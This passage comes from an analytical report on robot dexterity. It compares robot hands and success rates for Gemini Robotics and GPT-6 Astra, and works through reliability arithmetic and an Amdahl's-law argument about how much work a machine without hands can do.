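Engineers could settle much of this with a modern version of the carousel. They would start with identical copies of a model trained on text and video. One copy, the walker, would control a robot with sensitive hands for several months and choose its own actions. Another, the passenger, would receive all the walker's camera images, force readings and movement data but choose none of the actions. A third, the reader, would get only more text and ordinary video.

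All three copies would then answer typed questions about unfamiliar objects, such as whether a shelf will sag under a load of books, which of several knots will slip, or whether two people can get a sofa round a corner. Somebody would build each arrangement to check the answers. Experienced builders and furniture movers would answer the same questions to give the engineers a standard for judging the scores. The test would not require any copy to handle objects, because a machine without hands would obviously fail at that.

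A learner that is carried through the world might learn as much about it as one that moves itself, and both might learn more than one that only reads. In that case a machine would need records of touch and force, but these could be recorded from someone else's hands.

The case for bodies would hold if the walker clearly beat both of the others, and kept doing so however many recordings and however much text and video they received. That would mean that acting through a body teaches something about the world that no record of it can, and that a machine needs this knowledge even for desk work. The case against would hold if the reader matched the walker and the furniture movers on objects new to all of them.

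## How close robots have come to human dexterity

Several companies now build robot hands with about as many degrees of freedom as a person's, but the robots that use them still often fumble. The cause may be the hand or the software that controls it. Which one it is matters for forecasts, because engineers can copy better software onto every robot in an afternoon but have to manufacture each better hand.

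### The hands

Google DeepMind uses the SharpaWave, a five-fingered hand, on Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that the hand has 22 degrees of freedom. 1X's hand for its household humanoid, NEO, has 25. A human hand has about 20, so the best robot hands now match human hands in degrees of freedom.

Boston Dynamics' new hand for its humanoid Atlas has four fingers and 13 degrees of freedom, four in the thumb and three in each of the other fingers, as Фокин reported in *Робот Atlas остался без мизинца* (2026). The previous hand had three fingers and seven degrees of freedom. Before leaving out the little finger, staff fastened their own little fingers to their ring fingers for a day and checked what they could no longer do. They decided that a fifth finger would not be worth three more actuators, the motors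 that move the joints. The test was short, and the staff still had all the other advantages of a human hand, but it suggests that the number of degrees of freedom is a poor measure of dexterity.

Alberto Rodriguez, who directs robot behaviour at Boston Dynamics, said of the older Atlas hand in Popular Science's *Robot hands are becoming more human* that "we can grasp almost anything that we throw at it". The new hand's extra joints let it turn an object while holding it, regrip one that starts to slip, and hold a drill while pressing its button. *드릴로 구멍 뚫고 너트 조이고… 현대차 '아틀라스' 손의 진화* (김, 2026), a Korean news story, reports that it can also drill a hole in wood and tighten a nut with its fingertips.

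Rodriguez also told IEEE Spectrum that hands are "a ruthless design trade-off" (Lee, 2026, *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*). He thinks many current designs sacrifice reliability and ease of manufacture. Each extra degree of freedom usually needs another actuator, with its own gears and wiring. To keep the hand human-sized, engineers must shrink the actuators, and small actuators tend to be weak or delicate unless they are expensive. Engineers can instead put the actuators in the forearm, where many of the muscles that move a human hand are, and use cables as tendons, but cables stretch and wear.

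More parts also mean more breakdowns. If each actuator has a 1 percent chance of failing in any month, a robot with 22 actuators in each hand has a 36 percent chance of at least one failure that month, and a robot with 13 in each hand has a 23 percent chance. Boston Dynamics builds its actuators into the finger joints as modules that a technician can replace. The company accepted one fewer finger and a hand slightly larger than the average person's so that a factory could produce the hand in large numbers and repair it.

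IEEE Spectrum concluded that a hand with everything packed into human dimensions will be very fragile or very expensive, and probably both, and that for now such hands are good only for research and demos. Rodriguez has a rival design to promote, but the magazine's conclusion matches Brooks's complaint that nobody has made jointed fingers tough enough for industrial work.

Engineers can match or beat the human hand on toughness, force, sensor density or dexterity, but only on one of these at a time. An industrial gripper, for example, can squeeze harder than any person. In the blog post *Robot Hands Are Getting Better*, itcanthink is most impressed by how the human hand combines all four. The hand also repairs itself, and a blister heals in about a week.

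Robot hands are probably furthest behind human hands in touch. The new Atlas hand has touch sensors on its fingertips and palm, but a human hand has about 17,000 touch units. Sensors are useless unless the control program uses their data. Parada describes DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 as converting "vision and language input into motor control", which leaves out touch. Boston Dynamics has only run its first experiments in transferring skills from simulation to the real hand.

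### Light bulbs and ziplock bags

In July 2026, Google DeepMind published success rates for Gemini Robotics 2, a vision-language-action model that can control a whole humanoid or a two-armed robot. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports the rates by task.

| Robot | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2 with SharpaWave hands | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
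| | Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Dustpan | 32% |
| Apollo 2 with Inspire hands | Picking things up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Picking things up from a table | 68.4% |
| | Picking things up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Franka Duo arms with two-fingered grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| | Sorting varied tools into kits | 78.9% |
| | General pick and place | 74.2% |

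The light bulb tasks are the most revealing, because the robot used the same type of hand for both but was far better at taking a bulb out than at putting one in. A bulb that is already in the socket has its thread engaged, and the socket holds it steady. To put one in, the robot has to line up the thread, perhaps with its own fingers blocking the view, whereas a person can feel the thread catch. Google DeepMind's product page for the model, *Gemini Robotics 2*, gives screwing in a light bulb as an example of the finesse the model makes possible, but omits the failure rate of about two in three.

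These middling scores also help distinguish the limits of the hardware from the limits of skill. A hand that successfully handles a ziplock bag four times in ten must have enough joints and strength for the task. The other six attempts presumably fail because the program moves the fingers wrongly or lacks touch feedback from them. A score of zero would have been harder to interpret, because the hand might have been physically incapable of the task.

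Humanoid Guide describes "a widening gap" between dependable grippers and fragile humanlike hands, but one set of results can't show that a gap is widening, and the grippers attempted different tasks from the hands. Having both kinds of robot tie the same bag would be more informative. Still, the two-fingered robot did strikingly well at precise insertion. A parallel gripper can only open and close, so once the arm is in place the program has one movement to control, compared with 22 in each SharpaWave hand.

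The five SharpaWave scores are all multiples of four, which would fit 25 attempts at each task. If so, a score of 36 percent means nine successes, and the robot's true success rate could easily be anywhere from 20 to 55 percent. The differences between the bottom four tasks would then mean very little, but the difference between taking a bulb out and putting one in would be much too large to be due to chance.

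### Tongs and trousers

Parada wrote in July that the team was still working on precision and speed "to achieve human-level dexterity". By November, Google DeepMind's page for the next version, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, said that the model "unlocks human-level dexterity". The company had tested it on more than 200 tasks, including pipetting liquids and tying a bow on a gift box. Success rates were 30 to 100 percent higher than an earlier model's, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20 to 30 percent faster.

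Those increases are relative, so if robots had succeeded at a type of task 40 percent of the time, they would now succeed 52 to 80 percent of the time. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives results for seven individual tasks.

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
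| Taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Brushing rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

Few people would call someone dexterous if they could fold trousers only two times in five. The gains are still impressive, and most of them probably came from better control, since both versions run on Apollo 2 with SharpaWave hands and on Franka Duo arms with grippers. If robots can raise their success rate with tongs from 5 percent to 100 percent by learning to use hardware they already have, Moore's "long time" begins to look doubtful.

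However, it's hard to tell how fast this progress was. Gemini Robotics 2 scored 32 percent on a dustpan task in July, but the earlier model in November's comparison scored zero on a dustpan task. Either the tasks differed or the earlier model was not the one from July. The earlier model might also have scored zero because it had never practised the task, in which case much of the gain came from practice on that task rather than greater general skill.

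The robot's results with the trousers are hard to explain if touch is the main obstacle. Folding them, like folding the towels in the roboticist Benjie Holson's example, should require no feeling in the fingers, but the robot usually failed. It never failed with the tongs, even though they kept its fingers from touching the pastry. A pastry stays still and can be held slightly crooked, but cloth changes shape whenever the robot moves it, so each fold depends on how well the last one went.

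### Fifty brackets in a row

Google DeepMind also tested the model outside the laboratory, with Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the trial on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. An Apollo 2 robot took loose metal brackets out of a bin and placed them in containers in the order required on the line. One model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The system succeeded 96 percent of the time.

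Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said that performance improved markedly after a few weeks of additional training and dropped only slightly when the robots moved to the real lines. The small drop is encouraging because factories have lighting, clutter and worn parts that a laboratory may not reproduce. But 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that the company did not disclose how long the task took, how many attempts the robots made or how fast the line was running. The company also did not publish how often people had to step in, or the error rate of the people who normally do the job.

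Nor is it clear what the robots did 96 percent of the time. If each bracket counts as a separate attempt, and failures are independent, the chance of handling *n* brackets in a row without a mistake is

*P = pⁿ*

where *p* is the chance of success with each one. For 50 brackets at 96 percent, *P* is about 13 percent. At 99.9 percent it is about 95 percent. If the 96 percent instead refers to filling a whole container of, say, ten brackets, the robot must be handling single brackets correctly about 99.6 percent of the time, and it would get through 50 of them 82 percent of the time. The same headline figure could therefore describe a robot that rarely finishes a batch of 50 or one that usually does.

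A production line that needed a bracket every 20 seconds would use 1,440 of them in an eight-hour shift. A robot that handled 96 percent of them correctly would make about 58 mistakes, so somebody would have to watch it and it would save no labour. At 99.9 percent it would make one or two, and one person could look after many robots.

Failures may not be independent. For example, if most of them happen when the bin is nearly empty, the robot will have more perfect runs than the formula predicts, but its bad runs will be worse. A supervisor might prefer this because they would know when to watch.

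Recovery from errors makes an even bigger difference. A person who drops a bracket picks it up again, and nobody counts this as a failure. Suppose the robot gets one more try whenever it notices a mistake that it can still put right. If *d* is the chance that it notices a given mistake in time, its chance of success with each bracket rises from *p* to

*p + (1 − p) × d × p*

The second term is the chance of failing, noticing, and then succeeding. With *p* at 96 percent, the results are as follows.

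| Mistakes noticed in time | Success with each bracket | Success with 50 in a row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 13% |
| Half | 97.9% | 35% |
| Nine in ten | 99.5% | 76% |
| All | 99.8% | 92% |

The robot's hands are equally clumsy in every row. When it notices nine in ten of its mistakes, even unlimited retries would raise the last figure only from 76 to 81 percent, because it still misses the other one in ten. The table assumes that a second try is as likely to work as the first, which is too generous if the bracket has fallen somewhere the fingers can't reach. The 96 percent may also already include retries, in which case the robot has less to gain than the table suggests.

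Cameras can reveal some of a robot's mistakes. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports 91.3 percent accuracy at finding key moments in video, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. That should be good enough to notice an empty compartment, but it is much too slow to save a slipping glass, since a person starts to adjust their grip within about a tenth of a second. To respond to slips, a robot would need something faster, probably involving sensors in the hand.

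Some robots have already become very reliable at particular jobs. RL-100, a system that learned from human demonstrations and then by trial and error on real robots, completed all 1,000 of its test attempts across eight tasks. It also ran a juicing station in a shopping mall for about seven hours without a failure. A system that failed 0.3 percent of the time would have only a one-in-twenty chance of completing 1,000 attempts without a failure, so RL-100's overall failure rate under those conditions was probably lower. At a 0.3 percent failure rate, a robot would complete 50 attempts in a row about 86 percent of the time. Another project, CLIFT, turned a robot's failures at work into new training examples for a Gemini Robotics model and reported near-perfect results on several precise tasks after two rounds.

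Engineers can apparently raise a learned robot's success rate from 96 to above 99 percent when they choose the job in advance and keep training on the robot's failures, so it is no longer plausible that learned robots are inherently too unreliable for real work. General models can do more tasks but are less reliable, and nobody has yet combined their breadth with the reliability of robots trained for a chosen job.

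### Jobs nobody has rehearsed

Google DeepMind's page for Gemini Robotics 2 says the model can complete tasks "even if it hasn't been trained on them before". A press report quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot* says AI models can't yet perform a wide range of complex tasks without specific training. Both may be true, since moving an unfamiliar watering can to a shelf takes much less new skill than tying an unfamiliar knot. But a new factory worker can start sorting brackets after a few minutes of instruction, while Apollo 2 improved over a few weeks of training.

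Homes are harder for robots than factories because every kitchen is laid out differently and people move things around. In October 2026, Figure introduced a system designed to work in unfamiliar homes. Robots in homes also have to avoid people. Gemini Robotics 2.5 can adjust a robot's movements during a task to avoid hazards. According to 智东西, this raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 33 percent near obstacles and 43 percent near people.

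The fifteen challenges in Holson's humanoid Olympics are a useful test because he doesn't sell the robots that attempt them. Of the seven results for Gemini Robotics 2.5, hanging a cardigan is the closest to one of his tasks. The robot succeeded 62 percent of the time, but this does not meet his dress-shirt challenge, which requires turning out the sleeve and fastening the button, probably the hardest parts.

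Public competitions, such as the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, have the advantage that the audience can see the robots fail. But a winner may have needed only one good run, which is almost no evidence of whether the robot would succeed 60 percent of the time or 99 percent. Placing a robot in a reliability bracket takes hundreds of attempts, which would be tedious for spectators.

### How fast they work

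Someone with poor dexterity can often complete a task eventually. The woman with anaesthetised fingertips did light her match, but much more slowly, so a test that recorded only success would have missed most of what she had lost. Success rates may miss a similar weakness in robots, particularly if the robots have no time limit.

Parada conceded in July that the robots had "more to advance in movement speed". The 20 to 30 percent improvement in November is relative to another model, not to a person. If a robot took three times as long as a person, it would still take 2.3 times as long after becoming 30 percent faster. For the Mercedes-Benz trial, even the robot's time per bracket is unknown.

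Slowness matters less than it seems to in some jobs. A robot that takes twice as long as a person but works two shifts handles the same number of brackets in a day. On a moving production line, though, the part has to arrive on time. And some actions, such as catching a cup as it tips, work only at speed, so a robot that must move slowly to be accurate can't do them.

### A test for human-level dexterity

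In a convincing test of human-level dexterity, outsiders would choose perhaps a hundred manual tasks and keep them secret until the day. Several would depend on touch, such as finding a key in a full bag. Ordinary adults and the robot would get the same objects and instructions, and one practice attempt each. The robot would have to use the same pair of hands for every task, with nobody controlling it. The organisers would publish every attempt, including how long it took, what broke and whether anyone had to help.

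The robot would have human-level dexterity if it matched the typical adult's success rate and speed on nearly all of the tasks. Brooks's standard of a six-year-old would be easier to meet, and the organisers could measure it by testing six-year-olds on the same tasks. They would also have to have the robot repeat a few everyday tasks many times. To be reasonably confident that it fails less than once in a thousand attempts, they would need to see about 3,000 successes in a row. A robot whose fingers wore out before the end would also fail, although better control might not have prevented the wear.

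If the robot did badly, a third group of skilled operators could help explain why by attempting the same tasks while controlling the robot's hands remotely. If they succeeded at a task where the robot's own program failed, the program would be at fault. If both failed, the hands would be the more likely cause. But the operators would need to feel what the robot's fingers were touching. Otherwise, they might fail only because tasks like buttoning a shirt are hard without a sense of touch.

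## Whether smarter language models control robots better

When a robot with good hands fumbles, its program is probably at fault, and a better program could come from outside the robotics industry. Google DeepMind trained its Gemini Robotics models specifically to move robots. General language models such as Claude and GPT-6 Astra learn mainly from text, images and code, and they have become much better at mathematics and programming. If that progress carries over to controlling robots, it may also close the gap Moore described. Otherwise, engineers will have to work on dexterity separately.

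Better reasoning in a language model might carry over fully to robot control, so that the model also moves a gripper better. It might carry over only to planning, making the model better at deciding which cup to pick up but not at picking it up. Or it might help indirectly, because a smarter model could write control programs, design rewards and train policies, and those programs and policies would then move the robot without the model.

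### From motor forces to ready-made policies

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, a report that Anthropic published in July, tested twelve language models on several robot bodies. The simplest were simulated devices such as a pendulum that has to stay upright. The others were a simulated arm with a gripper, working in a kitchen; the Unitree Go2, a robot dog with 12 degrees of freedom; and the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29. The team also let some models steer a real Go2 around an office. There were four ways of controlling a robot, though not every body allowed all four:

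- In direct control, the model chose each action itself, such as the force at every joint of the dog or the next movement of the arm's gripper.
- In programmatic control, it wrote a Python program that turned sensor readings into actions.
- In reinforcement learning, it designed the rewards and the network, then trained a policy by trial and error.
- In policy control, it gave commands to a policy that engineers had already trained, or decided whether to accept the movements that the policy proposed.

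| Body | How the model controlled it | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Joint forces, a program or a newly trained policy | Never stood up from a collapsed position |
| Robot dog | A program | Balanced for nearly two seconds |
| Robot dog | Steering a ready-made walking policy | 54 out of 100 on eleven navigation tasks |
| Arm | Direct gripper movements | Completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks |
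| Arm | The same, with a tool for measuring distance | Completed 32% of a smaller set |

In the kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove, the model received camera images and readings from the gripper's force sensors after every movement. Claude Mythos Preview did best, with about 11 successes in 200 attempts, and several models had none. Newer models reached and grasped the right object more often before failing, though.

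The distance tool was a cursor that the model could move over the gripper camera's picture to identify an object and get its distance. On ten of the tasks, the tool raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6 to 32 percent. Depth maps, which show the distance of everything in the picture at once, hardly helped. The model could evidently use a distance once it had one, so much of its trouble was judging where things were.

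The models had similar problems controlling the real robot dog. Claude Opus 4.6 detected a small bin ahead, misjudged it as safely off to the left, and walked the dog into it. Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target's reflection in a glass door and sent the dog charging at the door. No model completed a lap of the office corridors.

Letting the models reason for longer made little difference to most of the results and sometimes made them worse. This is some evidence against the idea that better reasoning leads directly to better movement. However, newer models differ from older ones in more than how long they reason. The team's overall score, which averages nearly all the tasks on a common scale, rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview.

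Ready-made policies helped a lot, but the language models were poor at supervising them. Berman and colleagues paired each language model with MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model that can already do many of the kitchen tasks. Every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone, partly because the language models overrode movements that would have worked. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all, some of the newer language models helped a little.

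### Eighty-three commands a second

To keep a legged robot upright, a controller has to send about 83 commands a second, or one every 12 milliseconds. Without extended reasoning, the language models managed 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second, or one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The shortfall is therefore between

*83 ÷ 0.4 ≈ 208* and *83 ÷ 0.2 = 415*

or roughly 200 to 400 times. At high reasoning settings, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds over each turn, which makes the shortfall about 1,200 to 5,000 times. If models became twice as fast every year, the ones that answer without reasoning would catch up in eight or nine years. If they became four times as fast, it would take about four.

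Berman and colleagues avoided this problem by pausing the simulator while the model chose its next action, so a falling robot stayed in mid-air. Even then, no model got the humanoid to its feet, so these models would have failed at any speed. The team did not pause the simulator for the arm, but an arm fixed in place doesn't fall over while it waits, so slowness probably has little to do with the 5.5 percent success rate either.

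GPT-6 Astra came out two months later, and someone tested it on a walking quadruped without pausing the robot while the model computed. According to Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a Chinese news report, Astra took over control at 50 commands a second but failed after five seconds because it could not respond fast enough.

Models trained for robots used to be slow too. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, says the largest version of Google's RT-2, the first vision-language-action model, gave only one to three commands a second. Its successors are faster partly because they commit to several movements at a time, but a language model that did this would act on images several seconds old.

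A more promising solution is to leave balance to a small, fast program and use the language model to choose where to go and what to do. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes a humanoid that handled objects this way. This works only if the fast program can already perform the tasks that require quick reactions. Engineers have good programs of this kind for walking. A program that could do the same for fingers, tightening them as a wet glass began to slip, would already have much of what roboticists call dexterity.

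### Writing the program first

A language model doesn't have to keep up with the robot if it writes the program beforehand. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks* describes CaP-X, a set of tests from Nvidia and three American universities. Twelve models wrote code for seven tasks, from lifting a cube to coordinating two arms. When the models had ready-made commands, such as one that grasps and lifts an object, they only had to put them in the right order. The researchers then replaced these with the simpler commands they were built from, which find the object's outline in an image, work out its distance, choose a grip and calculate the joint angles. Success rates dropped sharply, and in a single attempt no model was as reliable as programs written by people.

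The models could apparently do more of the detailed work of carrying out a plan than their first attempts suggested. The researchers also built a system called CaP-Agent0, which needed no further training. It wrote nine versions of each program at once and combined them, reused functions that had worked before, and received a written report after every step of what had changed. Using only the low-level parts, it matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks.

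In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026) used an ordinary software agent running Claude Opus 4.5. The agent wrote a script, ran it in a simulator, checked what had gone wrong and tried again, much as it would debug a website. When the robot kept failing to lift a bowl in one task, the agent compared the bowl's coordinates before and after, found that the gripper was pushing the bowl away as it approached, and rewrote the script to lower the gripper from directly above. Across three collections of simulated tasks, the agent succeeded 85 to 96 percent of the time.

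One of those collections, LIBERO, also supplied the kitchen tasks in the Anthropic tests, where the same model completed fewer than 5.5 percent. The set-up must explain most of this difference. Tsui and colleagues gave the agent the exact position of every object, so it never had to judge distance from a picture. It could also start again many times. If a robot succeeds 5.5 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten fresh attempts is

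*1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 43%*

When limited to ten attempts, the agent solved 70.6 percent of the LIBERO tasks. Repeated attempts could therefore explain much of the gap, and the exact positions and the freedom to write programs could explain the rest.

Even with exact positions, the agent never got a peg into a hole, because it could not line the peg up closely enough with a series of separate commands. Finding a working script took 2 to 25 minutes on average, depending on the kind of task, but the finished script could then run without the model.

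Models can also train policies instead of writing programs, but most did worse at this in the Anthropic tests. Only GPT-5.4 consistently trained a good policy for a pinball-like game, and it played the game poorly itself. So a model can build a good controller for a task it can't do well directly. Training on specific tasks can also make up for a lack of general ability. The CaP-X researchers rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, whenever its code worked in simulation, and its success rate at stacking cubes rose from 4 to 44 percent.

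### Astra and the toy piano

A few years ago, language models could do little for a robot except plan. Google's 2022 SayCan system used one to break a request, such as cleaning up a spill, into steps, and left the movements to other software. Benjie Holson, who proposed the humanoid Olympics, said that "ordering the steps is the easy part" when he explained his old doubts about language models in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

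Even planning was still hard for language models in 2025. That year the company Andon Labs had them run errands around an office with a robot vacuum cleaner, such as bringing somebody butter. The best model completed 40 percent of the tasks, while people averaged 95 percent. The robot had no hands, so the models were failing at things like navigation and working out what the person wanted, rather than at dexterity.

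GPT-6 Astra seems to do much more than plan. Williams says that Astra specifies the exact positions the gripper should move to, and that it was briefly ahead of specialised robot models on the RoboDojo benchmark. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, a blog post for the data company Toloka, compared ways of using Astra on a two-armed robot. When Astra looked at the camera images and chose the movements itself, it succeeded 90 percent of the time on a test of selecting objects, against 30 percent for conventional control software. When it could only choose from a list of preset movements, it succeeded 25 percent of the time on an easier test. If Astra were good only at planning, the preset movements should have helped it.

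Tasks that require precise contact are still difficult. Huxiu reports a test in which Astra put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that Astra scored 81.9 percent on RoboDojo, but it first studied successful demonstrations and then had up to ten times the usual number of steps. The extra steps alone roughly tripled its success rate, because it could notice a failed action and try again. It could not rely on retries as easily with real robots, since a failed attempt may break something. It also did better with commands for hand position than for joint angles, which suggests that it relies on conventional software for part of the work.

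Yet by October a general model, Astra, could improve a specialised one by reviewing the movements it proposed. Astra and π0.5, a Physical Intelligence model, did much better together than either did alone. The models in the Anthropic tests had mostly hindered MolmoAct. The tasks and policies were different, so this isn't a clean comparison, but transfer from general intelligence would produce this kind of change.

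In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis tested models on a simulated Unitree G1, the humanoid that no model could get to stand up in July. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and then faced ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

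Every model, strong or weak, walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. They are unlikely to have all learned to balance a humanoid since July, so the skill probably came from the equipment. Artificial Analysis connected the models to the robot as coding agents, so a model could write a program and let it run at full speed instead of sending each command itself. The set-up probably also included a walking controller. If so, the test is a poor measure of balance and a much better measure of what the models could do with the arms and hands.

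The results varied greatly by task. GPT-6.2 Astra made no mistakes at playing melodies on a toy piano or adding numbers on an abacus, where the keys and beads can move in only one way. It also made no mistakes at fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor, which required more than a good plan because the part had to be fully seated. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, all the models together got five dishes into the rack, and none of them got any laundry, which can move in many ways, into the washing machine.

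Another comparison better supports the idea that only planning transfers. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that four general models beat specialised robot policies at following instructions and understanding space. All four lost to a specialised policy called Paimon at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it. When the instruction mentioned the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. It could control the arms well enough, but its original plan had not included using the handles, so some failures that look like clumsiness may be failures of planning.

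### Gains that coding scores don't predict

If general intelligence transfers to robotics, models that are better at other tasks should also control robots better. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compared 21 language models on 13 coding benchmarks and on the company's own index of robot control. The two rankings correlated at 0.81, where 1 would mean identical rankings. That correlation is high, but it doesn't show that skill at coding causes skill with robots, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything.

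The latest models also broke the pattern. In Playground's index, a lead of *d* points multiplies the odds of outscoring a rival by

*10^(d/400)*

GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating was 382 points higher than its coding scores predicted, which multiplies its odds of winning by about nine. Claude Fable 5.2's rating was 190 points higher than predicted, which multiplies its odds by about three. Allowing for general intelligence as well as coding barely changed these figures. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was much better at coding than Gemini 4 Argon, but its robot rating was only 70 points higher, which multiplies its odds by about 1.5.

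Playground, which sells robot evaluations, believes that OpenAI and Anthropic have been training their models specifically to use robots, but it can't confirm this from its results. If it is right, much of the recent progress came from the robot-specific training that transfer was supposed to make unnecessary. The gains could instead be a by-product of training in spatial skills. OpenAI promoted the first GPT-6 Astra partly for building three-dimensional models of things like houses and car transmissions. Training for that could easily improve a model's sense of where objects are, which was one of the main weaknesses in the Anthropic tests. Coding and general benchmarks may not measure this ability well.

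### What the next models should show

The idea that general intelligence helps only with planning has become hard to defend since September, at least for grippers and stiff objects. It is well established that general intelligence helps indirectly in simulation, where agents already write working control programs. It may also speed up the training of specialised robot models. One researcher gave Astra recordings from a real robot, and according to Huxiu, Astra turned them into a simulation where other policies could be trained. Whether general intelligence transfers fully to robot control is still open, because the most impressive models may have been trained with robots, and they still do badly with cloth and parts that fit closely together.

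| If general intelligence helps | The next models should | It would be surprising if |
|---|---|---|
| With physical control as a whole | Improve at pegs and laundry roughly in step with other skills, without robot training | Coding scores kept rising while laundry stayed near zero |
| Only with planning | Choose better steps but carry out each step no better | They improved even when people supplied the steps |
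| Indirectly | Write better programs and train better policies | Those programs and policies were no better than the last model's |

Overall success rates can't distinguish between these three explanations, since the rates would rise under all of them. A fairly easy way to test the role of planning would be to give successive models the same written steps for each task, including details such as holding the pot by its handles. Any remaining difference between an old model and a new one would come from how well they moved the robot.

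To measure indirect help, testers could give a model unlimited time to prepare, then disconnect it and run only the programs and policies it produced. Every model would need the same ready-made controllers, or testers might mistake a better walking program for a smarter model. The simulator would also have to keep running while a connected model computes its response, because otherwise the test would not show the advantage of a program that can react immediately.

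The *Embodied First Exam* (2026) gives unmodified coding agents a robot's control interface and lets them decide how to produce the movements. If testers recorded those decisions, they could see whether stronger models more often steered the robot themselves or wrote programs to do it.

None of these tests would show whether the skill was a by-product. To find out, a developer would have to train two models that differed only in whether they had learned from robot data, and then have both load the washing machine. AI companies could run this experiment now, but they would have to be willing to publish what their models learned from.

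## How much a machine without hands can do

A language model that can't load a washing machine can still write contracts and software, and it can ask somebody else to do the laundry, so its clumsiness may limit it very little. Moore's doubt about the singularity makes sense only if clumsiness would hold back even a machine that is cleverer than any person. Whether it would depends on how much work requires hands and how easily a machine can get others to do that work.

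### Work that people can do from home

The share of jobs that people can do from home is a rough guide to how much work a machine could do through a computer. Dingel and Neiman (2020) estimated that share in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* to learn how many people could keep working through a lockdown. They used surveys of what each US occupation involves and ruled out occupations in which, for example, handling objects was very important or most people worked outdoors every day. They concluded that people could do 37 percent of US jobs entirely from home. Those jobs pay better than average and account for 46 percent of wages. In poorer countries, people can do a smaller share of jobs from home.

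Dingel and Neiman regard 37 percent as an upper bound on the share of jobs that can be done entirely at home, according to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*. The figure could be too low for a machine, because it includes an occupation only if people can do all of it at home. It excludes the hours a surgeon spends reading scans and writing notes, and the time a builder spends pricing jobs and ordering materials. The figure could also be too high, because some people who see a therapist by video would not want to see a machine.

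Machines can't yet do all the work that needs no hands. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 240 freelance projects, including animations, architectural drawings and data analysis, that clients had already paid people to complete. An agent's score is the share of projects on which human judges find its work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent in October 2025 scored 2.5 percent, or six projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, about twice the score of Opus 4.8. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reports 41.3 percent for that model, or 99 projects, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

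Some of that rise came from better software around the models, which helps them use tools and keep track of long jobs. The index is also demanding, because a nearly finished animation scores the same as a blank file. Even so, the best public model fell short on 141 projects that required no hands. For that kind of work, in late 2026, the main limit on machines is still what they can do at a computer, though that may soon change at the current rate of improvement.

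### The bottleneck formula

Suppose machines do become perfect at desk work. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl used a simple argument in 1967 to show why adding processors to a computer speeds it up less than people hope, and the same argument applies to an economy. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

*1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)*

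When *s* grows without limit, *p/s* shrinks to nothing and leaves

*1 / (1 − p)*

| Share of work sped up | That share is ten times faster | That share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 37% (jobs people can do at home) | 1.50 times | 1.59 times |
| 46% (the same jobs by wages) | 1.71 times | 1.85 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |

With *p* at 0.37, even an infinitely fast intellect raises output by only 59 percent. That is about as much as 23 years of growth at 2 percent a year, but far short of a singularity. With *p* at 0.9, output rises tenfold, and the remaining tenth of the work takes up all the time. Doubling the speed of that tenth would double output, to 20 times its original level. If the formula is right, dexterity becomes more valuable as machines get better at everything else.

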